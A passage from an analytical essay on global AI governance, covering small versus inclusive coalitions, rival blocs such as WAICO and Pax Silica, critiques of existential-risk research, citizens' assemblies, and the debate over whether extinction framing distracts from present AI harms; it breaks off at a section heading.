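People who want to start with a small group make a good counterargument that a wide agreement may never be reached. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a particular text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 70% for seven governments, 14% for 38, and 1 in 20,000 for all 193 members of the United Nations. Real talks rarely fail that badly because governments bargain. They change the text until everyone can accept it, and the easiest change is usually to make it weaker or vaguer.

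Speed matters more for AI than for most subjects because the technology changes within months. It may also be easier to settle a norm among people who already agree. Chesterman describes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's argument that expert communities have sometimes reframed new weapons technologies and established norms that later became the basis for wider cooperation. Chesterman notes that this takes time and requires letting "smaller, informal, and like-minded groups" settle the norms, even if this makes the rules more fragmented.

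Rules can spread without other countries' consent. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, applies to companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The EU also lets personal data flow more freely to countries whose laws it considers adequate. Brazil passed a similar law in 2018 and Kenya in 2019, although neither had a vote on the European one. Their governments had commercial reasons to copy the original rules, even though they may have felt no ownership of them.

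The global minimum corporate tax is a more direct example because it deals with countries that refuse to take part. The OECD and the G20 began the work, and in 2021 more than 130 countries accepted a minimum rate of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. If one country taxes them less, another can collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by staying outside. An AI agreement would be much stronger with an equivalent, such as a rule that participating countries would not sell chips to data centres that lack safety inspections.

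Neither case is a complete success for the small-group approach. Kenya and Nigeria declined to join the tax deal in 2021, and two years later African governments won a vote at the United Nations to begin work on a tax convention there. Garcia (2026), in *Global South Representation Won't Fix the World Order Without Power Redistribution*, treats this move toward the United Nations as one sign of a wider crisis in the international order, and argues that blocking reform of existing institutions may speed up fragmentation. The tax deal's largest problem, however, came from its own members, who agreed in January 2026 to exempt American-based multinationals from its main rules.

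Market pressure also has limits as a way to improve safety. European data law influences companies that want European customers, but the threat of losing those customers doesn't deter a person who downloads an open-weight model to plan an attack.

Supporters of small groups also fear that wider forums will dilute safety terms, and some representatives of developing countries have given them reason to. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, as saying "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". He said countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities. According to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, a text on AI from the organisation, whose members include China, Russia and India, calls for international regulation to balance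 development and security.

These statements don't show that poorer countries oppose limits on catastrophic risk. Someone can want cheap access to a medical chatbot and also want strict controls on models that could help build a biological weapon. Most present uses of AI don't involve frontier models, so a narrow agreement about the most dangerous capabilities would restrict a country like Mongolia very little. Safety provisions are more likely to be diluted when negotiators put every issue into one text, because a government can then trade a safety clause for better access to computing power.

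### Starting small and letting others in

One compromise is to begin with the few countries that matter most and settle in advance how others can join. Adan leaves room for this by accepting that there is "a time and place for tight-knit discussions", but she says that exclusive agreements will probably fail in most cases if they never expand. She also wants a substantial share of the early conversations to include the Global South.

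The Montreal Protocol and the minimum tax suggest what a defined way in would contain. For AI, the founders would be the states that host frontier developers and chip makers, and they would agree on a short list of safety rules. The founding text would then give every other country:

- published conditions for joining, based on what a country does and not on whose ally it is;
- extra time to comply, and money for inspectors or access to computing power;
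- a vote on changes, with a date for reviewing the original terms;
- a cost for staying outside, such as tighter limits on buying chips.

The vote and the review are meant to prevent lock-in. Founders have most reason to resist these provisions, because a group that can set the rules alone gains little in the short run by sharing control. Without them, countries that join later can only agree to follow rules set by others. Non-OECD countries that joined the tax talks, for instance, first had to commit to an earlier package of standards designed by the OECD and the G20. The American chip rule of November 2026 disadvantages excluded countries but offers them no vote and no date for a joint review.

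A small group also has to include the right countries. An agreement without China would omit one of the two leading AI powers, and its founding members could not count on market pressure to bring China in later. An agreement between the United States and China alone would be small and still cover most frontier AI development, but the two governments are now building separate coalitions.

### Rival coalitions in 2026

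China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. He warned an audience that included many delegates from developing nations about an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

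SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Vietnam, after a further round of signatures. India and Singapore, two of the countries that Abungu and colleagues consider most likely to be influential, are not among them. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify.

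The organisation is independent of the United Nations, though the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. A council of members will make its decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. Membership is supposed to be open to any state. The organisation's priorities are to help developing countries build AI skills and gain access to the technology, to match suppliers with users, and to support the UN's work on AI. The founding agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI.

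The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a coalition formed in December 2025 around chips, computing power and critical minerals. The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) says that membership depends on geopolitical alignment. It also says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a US-based, industry-funded body vet frontier models before they enter the US market. The essay argues that states with little capacity of their own are left to "accept this patron or that one", and recommends that they pool their resources regionally instead.

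Adan's forecast of competing coalitions has therefore broadly come true, but it is harder to say that exclusion was the cause. Even if all 38 WAICO members came from the 118 countries that the UN's advisory body found outside every initiative it counted, 80 of those countries would not have joined. In fact, China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya joined even though they had taken part in a Western-led summit in 2023 and signed its Bletchley declaration.

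WAICO members also had practical reasons to sign. According to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026), President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and a weather system for 30 of them. A poor country might want those whether or not it resented the G7. Exclusion probably made the offer more attractive, since China presents the organisation as a response on behalf of the Global South, but no available evidence shows how much resentment, as opposed to these benefits, influenced the decision to join.

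Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions, so the members have not split cleanly into two camps either. *A New Matrix of Multilateralism Is Emerging* (Raha, 2026) finds that many Global South countries avoid rigid blocs and choose partners issue by issue. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) similarly describes AI power as a matter of managing dependencies. Countries that behave this way could belong to WAICO and still accept safety rules from elsewhere.

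WAICO's effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how China uses it. Most members have limited technical capabilities, and SESEC considers it an open question whether the group will allow real pluralism or lead them to adopt Chinese standards. If those standards included serious tests for dangerous capabilities, the organisation could bring safety rules to countries that no Western forum has reached. If it mainly promotes Chinese models and treats regulation as an obstacle to development, it could make a later global agreement harder to reach. So far it has announced training and cooperation programmes but no binding safety rules.

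The coalitions are also only partly separated, which limits what each can control. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can fence off hardware supply chains but software leaks across the boundary. Pax Silica may be able to keep chips from a country that joins the other coalition, but neither coalition can keep an open-weight model within its own membership.

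## Whether a narrow group misjudges risk and imposes it on others

Even if every country followed the rules, a small group of rule-makers could write bad ones. Its members might think alike and miss the same danger. Or they might see the danger and accept it, because they expect to get much of the benefit while people elsewhere suffer most of the damage. Both are reasons to widen participation, though the people who could correct a mistake are not always those who would be harmed.

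### Cremer and Kemp on existential risk studies

The best-known argument about shared mistakes came from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the academic study of existential risk while working at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that helped to establish it. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and combines three beliefs:

- *Transhumanism:* there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the present human form.
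- *Total utilitarianism:* the best outcome has the most wellbeing in total, so adding happy people improves the world.
- *Strong longtermism:* in at least some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a risk. Under an influential definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore count as a catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men.

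They acknowledge that an unusual view can be correct, but they worry more that value judgments go unnoticed in conclusions that look technical. In *The Precipice*, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord rates AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years and recommends research on making advanced AI safe. A reader who doesn't see a high-technology future as humanity's goal could accept Ord's estimate but prefer to delay or stop advanced AI.

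Cremer and Kemp also think the field concentrates too much on single hazards and asks of each whether it could kill everyone. Climate scientists also assess how exposed and vulnerable societies are, and whether the response could do harm. The paper proposes four remedies:

1. Study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of ideal futures.
2. State moral and factual assumptions openly.
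3. Adopt methods from climate science and disaster research.
4. Recruit people who think differently, and put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

The same narrow group could carry out the first three. Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for the fourth: humanity's survival is a communal project, varied groups judge better, and voters block extreme measures that might kill them. To support the last reason, they point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. But that evidence is mostly about voters protecting themselves. Voters who would not tolerate a famine at home may still accept a danger to people abroad.

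The paper supports the inclusion argument but also complicates it. Cremer and Kemp think the field favours speculative dangers such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change. If they are right, a more varied group might conclude that the risk from AI is lower than the specialists believe, and ask for fewer precautions.

### Why similar experts share errors

A little statistics shows why similarity matters. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, each has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then:

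σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If ten experts are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, many of the errors cancel and the average of their estimates is typically off by only 3.2 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is off by 7.4 points, and adding more experts of the same kind barely helps, since the average of even a thousand would be off by 7.1.

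Ten less accurate people can still produce a better average than the ten experts if their errors have a correlation of only 0.1. If each is typically off by 15 points, their average is off by 6.5, which is more accurate than the experts' average. If each is off by 20, their average is off by 8.7, which is less accurate than the experts'. Breadth can therefore make up for a lack of expertise, but only up to a point.

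Experts can share an error by relying on the same argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that an expert's estimate of a disaster's probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Having ten colleagues accept the same argument does not lower the chance that it is wrong.

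Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers with different search methods look for the best solution to a problem. A randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to search alike and get stuck in the same places. But everyone in the model agrees on what counts as a better answer and recognises one when a teammate finds it. People who argue about extinction can't confirm in this way which answer is better, and some of them disagree about which future would be best. The model therefore supports using mixed teams to look for flaws in a safety test more strongly than it supports using mixed assemblies to set policy.

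Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, review experiments on how well groups solve problems. When researchers gave small groups many kinds of task, a single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. The way members interacted mattered more than their individual skill, and the better groups shared speaking time evenly. Variety in knowledge and ways of thinking also helped if members shared a goal. Most of this research covers routine work such as brainstorming and medical diagnosis, and Yang and Sandberg say nobody yet knows how far it applies to urgent decisions with very high stakes.

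Their review also contains evidence in favour of small groups. The geochemist Clair Patterson and a few allies warned about lead in the environment, and a handful of atmospheric chemists discovered the threat to the ozone layer. Yang and Sandberg count AI safety researchers among such committed minorities. So a narrow group can be very good at spotting a danger. Wider participation is more useful afterwards, when someone has to test the group's assumptions and decide what to do.

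### Several institutions overseeing one system

The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) give the most developed account of shared oversight in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They consider AI that could transform the Earth in ways no group of humans could stop. They expect that if one institution built something close to this, others would soon want a share of control, so they recommend preparing for joint oversight.

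They see several ways joint oversight could reduce risk. Institutions that pool their knowledge are less likely to take a risk by accident. They are also less likely to take one on purpose, because a government might endanger the public to advance its political agenda, but partners who share the danger and don't care about the agenda would object. Rivals who can control one system together also have less reason to race to build their own.

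One suggestion is to let every member of a diverse committee start a shutdown. Suppose a committee has five members and each has a 50% chance of missing a particular danger. If they judge independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time, but if they all reason alike, they will miss it 50% of the time. The drawback is that any member could also stop a safe system, by mistake or to gain an advantage.

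Critch and Krueger warn that partners can collude against the public, fall into groupthink, or each leave a well-known problem to the others. They also point to organisations that run very hazardous technology with few accidents, such as American air traffic control and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. This is good evidence for expertise, since these organisations depend on highly trained staff who are not chosen to represent humanity. But air traffic controllers agree on what an accident is and have decades of experience with near misses, while nobody has comparable experience with AI that could escape human control.

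Their argument also doesn't require very wide participation, since two companies and one government could form such a committee. Racing is reduced by including rivals, so this benefit is a much stronger reason to include China than to include Kenya.

### When one country decides and others bear the loss

Even a country that judges a risk correctly can have an incentive to impose it on others. Suppose a country can approve an AI project with worldwide benefits of 100 and a worldwide expected loss (damage multiplied by probability) of 200. If its share of the benefits is 40% and its share of the loss is 4% (about the American share of the world's population), it gains 40 and has an expected loss of only 8.

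| | Benefit | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding country | 40 | 8 | +32 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 192 | −132 |
| World | 100 | 200 | −100 |

A country that considers only its own interests will approve the project, although the world as a whole loses. It would approve it even if the worldwide loss were 900, because its own share would be 36. Its officials may understand the risk perfectly, so more research or smarter advisers would not change their decision.

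Wider participation could change the outcome, and not every country would have to take part. A group that received 70% of the benefits and bore half of the loss would weigh a benefit of 70 against a loss of 100 and refuse. The excluded countries could also pay the deciding country to stop, and any payment between 32 and 132 would leave both sides better off than if the project went ahead. For either solution, the other countries need a vote that counts or something to bargain with, and attending meetings doesn't guarantee them either.

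Real governments are less selfish than this one. They may care about foreigners, fear retaliation or expect to pay compensation. But companies make many of the decisions about frontier AI, and the incentive problem can be worse for them. A company can't lose more than it owns, so other people bear any damage beyond that.

### When the loss is extinction

If the project caused human extinction, people in the deciding country would die with everyone else. This could align their interests with the world's, depending on what their leaders take into account.

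Leaders who care about the survival of humanity as a whole would weigh their country's benefit of 40 against the full loss of 200, and stop. Leaders who count only their own citizens, 4% of the people who would die, would weigh the same 40 against a loss of 8, and go ahead. The country couldn't leave the damage to others, since everyone would face the same chance of death, but its average citizen would receive 16 times as much benefit as the average foreigner.

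A race makes restraint even harder. If leaders believe a rival will build the same system anyway, they lose 40 by refusing and may barely reduce the danger.

Some existential catastrophes would also spare the people who risked them. The rulers of a permanent worldwide tyranny, for example, might do very well while most people's prospects were ruined. *The perpetual technological cage*, an online essay, warns that if the United States or China developed superintelligence, that country could stop every other country from following and permanently limit their technological progress. When a commenter objected that a superintelligence might not obey any country, the author agreed that loss of control was the primary risk, but was considering what would happen if developers solved that problem. The argument from incentives is stronger for this kind of monopoly than for loss of control, which would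 also threaten the people who made the decision.

### Consent, and the call to prohibit superintelligence

A person can object to the project without calculating the risk, because the deciding country never asked the people it would endanger. This moral objection is separate from the claim that excluding people makes disaster more likely.

Suppose the expected loss were only 50. The rest of the world would bear 48 of it but receive benefits of 60, so it would gain overall. Imposing the risk could still be wrong, much as it is wrong to operate on an unwilling patient who would benefit. Conversely, if every government voted for a reckless project, it would be just as dangerous despite their consent. The inclusion argument depends on the claim about likelihood, and the moral claim supports the separate argument from fairness.

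Consent is also hard to obtain, because nobody can ask eight billion people individually and people not yet born can't answer. In practice, consent has to mean approval through a process that most people accept as fair.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They set conditions of both safety and consent for lifting it: broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025) reported the statement on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*.

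The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. A later Future of Life Institute listing shows about 134,000 signatures. By then, concern about advanced AI had spread far beyond the small field that Cremer and Kemp described in 2021.

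The statement doesn't define public buy-in or specify whose approval would count. American voters might approve of superintelligence while Indian and Nigerian voters rejected it. In a poll of Americans that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not been asking humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did". But the poll covered only Americans, and the institute was campaigning for the prohibition.

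### What citizens' assemblies on AI have asked for

Polls record quick reactions, whereas a citizens' assembly gives a small, roughly representative group time to hear from experts and discuss a subject before making recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of an assembly on AI. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who answered a survey, 177 volunteered, and the organisers drew 40 of them by weighted lottery. The 40 members met for four days in November 2025.

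In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 81% for malicious uses and 50% for biased decisions. Yet the assembly's 20 proposals deal mostly with more immediate problems. They include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and a task force on cybercrime. None is specifically about losing control of advanced AI, although the participants' opening message asks for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own.

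Cremer and Kemp write that people often become more concerned and readier to act after deliberating. The Swiss participants still wanted regulation afterwards, but on average they viewed AI more favourably than before. The organisers may have influenced this, since an AI research centre ran the event and a professor from the centre gave the introductory lecture. However, the participants rated the organisers as highly neutral.

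An Irish citizens' jury of 24 people also asked for strong regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), but it considered only health care. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has recommended a national citizens' assembly on how to deal with AI's effects across society, which would provide a broader test.

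These examples show that ordinary people can produce detailed recommendations on AI. They give little support to the idea that people will focus on catastrophic risk when consulted. A national assembly also cannot consent on behalf of foreigners. In the Swiss survey, 31% gave their own government the main responsibility for governing AI, and only 7% chose international organisations.

### Whether publics would accept more risk for growth

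Cremer and Kemp expect the public to be more cautious than governments. They cite surveys that found little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and they note complaints that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But most people expect no personal gain from a nuclear strike, whereas AI might offer a poor country better medical care and faster growth. African governments have made development a priority in their AI policies.

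In the invented project, for example, if people outside the deciding country are poor, each unit of benefit may be worth more to them than the table assumes. If it is worth more than 3.2 times as much, their 60 units of benefit outweigh their expected loss of 192, and they would vote for the project. Their choice might be reasonable, and it would answer the objection about consent, but wider participation would have increased the risk of catastrophe.

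### Expertise, secrecy and dissent

Wider participation can also be dangerous when decision-makers need secret information, such as details of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% with 20 people and 86% with 2,000. Secrecy can protect the powerful from scrutiny, but no sensible form of participation would give everyone the details.

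Deciding how much risk is acceptable usually doesn't require those details. Kent made a similar point in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), arguing that managers of physics facilities had in effect let the scientists they consulted set the acceptable risk of catastrophe, although the scientists' personal standards might not match those of the public or risk specialists. For AI, a small vetted group from several regions could estimate the danger, and a much wider group could decide how much to accept. The wider group would still have to trust the estimate, which is a good reason to choose experts from more than one country or company.

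Varied membership achieves little if people are afraid to disagree. Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about the reaction to the 2021 paper, that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication because they feared offending funders from effective altruism (EA), a movement that finances much of the research on existential risk. Several people who made funding decisions replied that such criticism would not count against anyone, and one offered to pay for more of it. Other commenters thought the paper was too broad and poorly argued. This is only Cremer's account, but scholars who believed that criticism would put their funding at risk might have stayed silent even if no funder would have punished them.

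Yang and Sandberg describe protecting dissent by giving extra rewards to forecasters who are right when the majority is wrong. They also cite an experiment in which a committed minority could change a group's convention once it made up about 25% of the members. Two newcomers on a committee of 40 would be far below that level, and if they also depended on the same funder as everyone else, they would have little reason to speak up.

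## How existential framing is said to crowd out present harms

Even a varied committee has limited time and can spend it on the wrong danger. Since 2023, critics have accused governments, funders and newspapers of making this mistake with AI by focusing on extinction instead of present harms. They disagree about who loses out and how talk of extinction causes the loss.

### The pause letter and the reply to it

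In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter asked whether humanity should let machines spread propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs and perhaps escape control. It also called for new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on AI-generated media and liability for harm that AI causes.

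The letter's list of supporting research begins with a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". Within days of the letter's publication, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, criticised the letter for "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported watermarks, but said the letter ignored harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and stole data, synthetic media reproduced oppression and polluted public information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people.

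They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds". People who think of a chatbot as a mind may trust it too much and blame it for harm that its maker should answer for. This objection doesn't depend on limited attention, because a society with unlimited time for AI policy could still hold the wrong party responsible.

Gebru and colleagues go too far when they write that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, because the audits and liability it calls for would help people whom AI systems harm today. But the letter doesn't mention data labellers, surveillance, or artists whose work companies use without permission. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* is milder, and accepts that misinformation, safety problems and effects on work are real risks, though not in the way the letter implies.

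### The objection spreads, June to November 2023

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main complaints in it. One is that doomsday stories push countries into a race to develop AI, which brings investment to technology companies, weakens the case for regulating them and makes a war with AI weapons more likely. The other is that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion. The editorial called for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them.

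In August, Bender wrote about the subject again with the sociologist Alex Hanna, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They blamed corporate research in particular. In their account, AI laboratories publish reports that outsiders cannot reproduce, people who fear extinction cite the reports, and regulators end up studying imaginary scenarios. Their example was a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

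Part of their case is less convincing now. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and denied that the models could reason. That is hard to reconcile with a model that can turn Firefox fixes into working attacks. But their list of harms doesn't depend on the comparison, because a wrongful arrest is just as bad however capable the software is.

Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist known for showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), she uses the word "excoded" for people whom algorithms harm, for instance by denying them a loan or a place on a transplant list. She argues that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to kill them. She wants work against lethal AI to start with weapons that choose their own targets.

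The Bletchley Park summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative, had said only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter of protest, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations that represent tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter's description of the summit as "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks.

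That letter makes two complaints, one about who was invited to the summit and one about its agenda. Inviting more people without changing the agenda would have addressed only the first. On the agenda, the signatories did not ask governments to ignore future dangers, but argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

| Text | Whose harms it names | What it asks for |
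|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues | Immigrants at "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by filtering AI output, artists, gig workers | Disclosure of training data and model designs, clear labels on synthetic media, makers accountable for outputs, a say for those most affected |
| Hanna and Bender in Scientific American | People wrongly arrested, targets of deepfake pornography, tenants and patients facing discrimination, Black and Indigenous families under heavier policing, underpaid workers | Policy based on peer-reviewed research into actual harms |
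| Buolamwini | People denied care, credit or work by an algorithm, people in range of autonomous weapons | Money and legislation for existing harms, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Open letter in Cantwell-Corn | Workers fired by algorithm, loan applicants judged by postcode, people under biometric surveillance, artists and small businesses | An equal seat for affected communities, action on present harms first |

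These four lists overlap a good deal on work and policing, but none includes the environment. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* does, citing an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day.

The summit's results gave the protesters some support. A researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* listed three: agreement that advanced models need thorough testing before release, a new British AI Safety Institute, and a proposal for an international panel. None of them would do much to help a worker fired by an algorithm. The declaration governments signed mentions bias, privacy and human rights but concentrates on frontier AI.

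### Five routes by which attention could move

A critic who says that existential risk "distracts" could mean several things. Let d be the amount that work on present harms loses for every unit of attention or money that goes to existential risk. If d is 1, every unit comes out of work on present harms; if d is 0, none does; and if d is negative, that work gains. The objection holds only if d is clearly above zero on at least one of the routes below, and d may well differ between them.

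Dramatic stories about extinction could draw public attention away from duller ones about present harms, such as benefit fraud software, because newspapers have limited space and readers have limited patience. But the total amount of AI coverage isn't fixed. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about AI in one month, 60 of them about present harms. A warning about extinction then raises interest in AI, and the next month they print 150 articles, 75 of them about present harms. The share has fallen from 60% to 50%, but the number has risen by 15, so a falling share alone doesn't show that present harms have lost coverage. Extinction warnings could also shift readers' concern away from present harms, although Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such shift when they tested this.

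If a research funder's budget is fixed, nearly all the money it spends on existential risk can come from work on present harms. But much of the funding for existential risk comes from donors who care specifically about that risk. If such a donor would otherwise have bought malaria nets, the loss falls on people at risk of malaria, and AI ethics loses no funding. The objection is stronger when applied to people than to donors' money, since a student can write only one thesis at a time. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports complaints that the safety community has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. It adds that some people on the safety side dispute this imbalance.

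The most intuitive version of the objection is that existential risk takes up legislative time that could go to present harms. But one bill can deal with both kinds of danger, as the pause letter's proposal on liability would have done. A law's design may matter more than the hours legislators spend on it. A law that applies only to models trained with enormous computing power won't cover a small program that screens job applicants, and legislators may still feel that they have dealt with AI.

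Critics say existential framing gives industry influence over the agenda. A company warns that its future products could be extremely dangerous, which makes it look both powerful and responsible, so officials ask it for advice. It then recommends rules that would apply to systems that don't exist yet but not to its current products. Hanna and Bender give the example of the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

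Bristow and colleagues list further benefits to companies, such as easier recruitment and more investment. They also mention the suspicion that large firms want burdensome rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. This suspicion is in tension with *Nature*'s complaint that doomsday talk weakens regulation. Both could be true if a firm wanted heavy rules for frontier models and light ones for everything else, but critics who make both accusations need to say which rules they mean.

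Even if companies benefit from talk of existential risk, that also doesn't prove that they caused it or that it is insincere. The pause letter asked the leading laboratories to stop their most valuable work, and according to Swoboda and colleagues, none did. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) nevertheless treats the fear of extinction as mainly an "ideological distraction". That conclusion relies on the paper's description of current models as narrow, which was already doubtful when the paper appeared.

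Existential framing can crowd out present harms by changing what counts as serious. If "serious" means that everyone might die, no number of wrongful arrests will qualify. Officials then stop counting some harms as safety problems, even if nobody moves money or cancels a hearing. Bristow and colleagues point out that using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased policing is not a matter of safety for the people it affects. They also note that AI ethics researchers often use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

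In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. This defined the institute's work more narrowly, but it is weak evidence for the distraction objection. The government's stated reason was national security and crime, which suggests that priorities other than existential risk can also displace work on bias.

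### The argument in two premises

Most people who raised this objection did so in newspapers, magazines or other writing for the public, and few set out their reasoning step by step. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, tried to reconstruct the argument, and their version has two premises.

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
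   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

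Funding for generative AI increased almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Critics of the distraction objection see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed researchers at about the same time. More investment could in any case pay for work on present problems too.

They accept that executives are prominent, but many academics and others without a commercial interest signed the same warnings. Executives have also dominated policy in industries such as tobacco and energy, usually while playing risks down. On the third effect, they find little evidence that companies talk mainly about the future. For example, Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024, and the company took the feature offline. A firm that deliberately frightened the public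 about AI would also risk bringing regulation on itself.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Critics of the distraction objection argue that its second premise fails because attention is not always zero-sum. They conclude that the objection is "largely unsupported", but accept that existential talk could cause some distraction.

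Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument, but not to reject it. Several parts of the argument are weaker than its conclusion suggests.

The first premise combines four effects, so it looks false as soon as one of them fails, but a critic needs only one to hold. If legislators did neglect hiring software because they were busy with superintelligence, it wouldn't matter whether investment had risen. The list also leaves out two of the five routes, research money and the definition of serious harm. The comparison with tobacco partly helps the critics, who accuse AI companies of playing down the harm their products do now, as tobacco companies did, while dramatising a different, later harm.

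The authors are right about the burden of proof, however. *Nature* and the others made causal claims with very little evidence. It is fair to call those claims unsupported, but that doesn't mean they have been disproved.

### The examples from 2024, two years later

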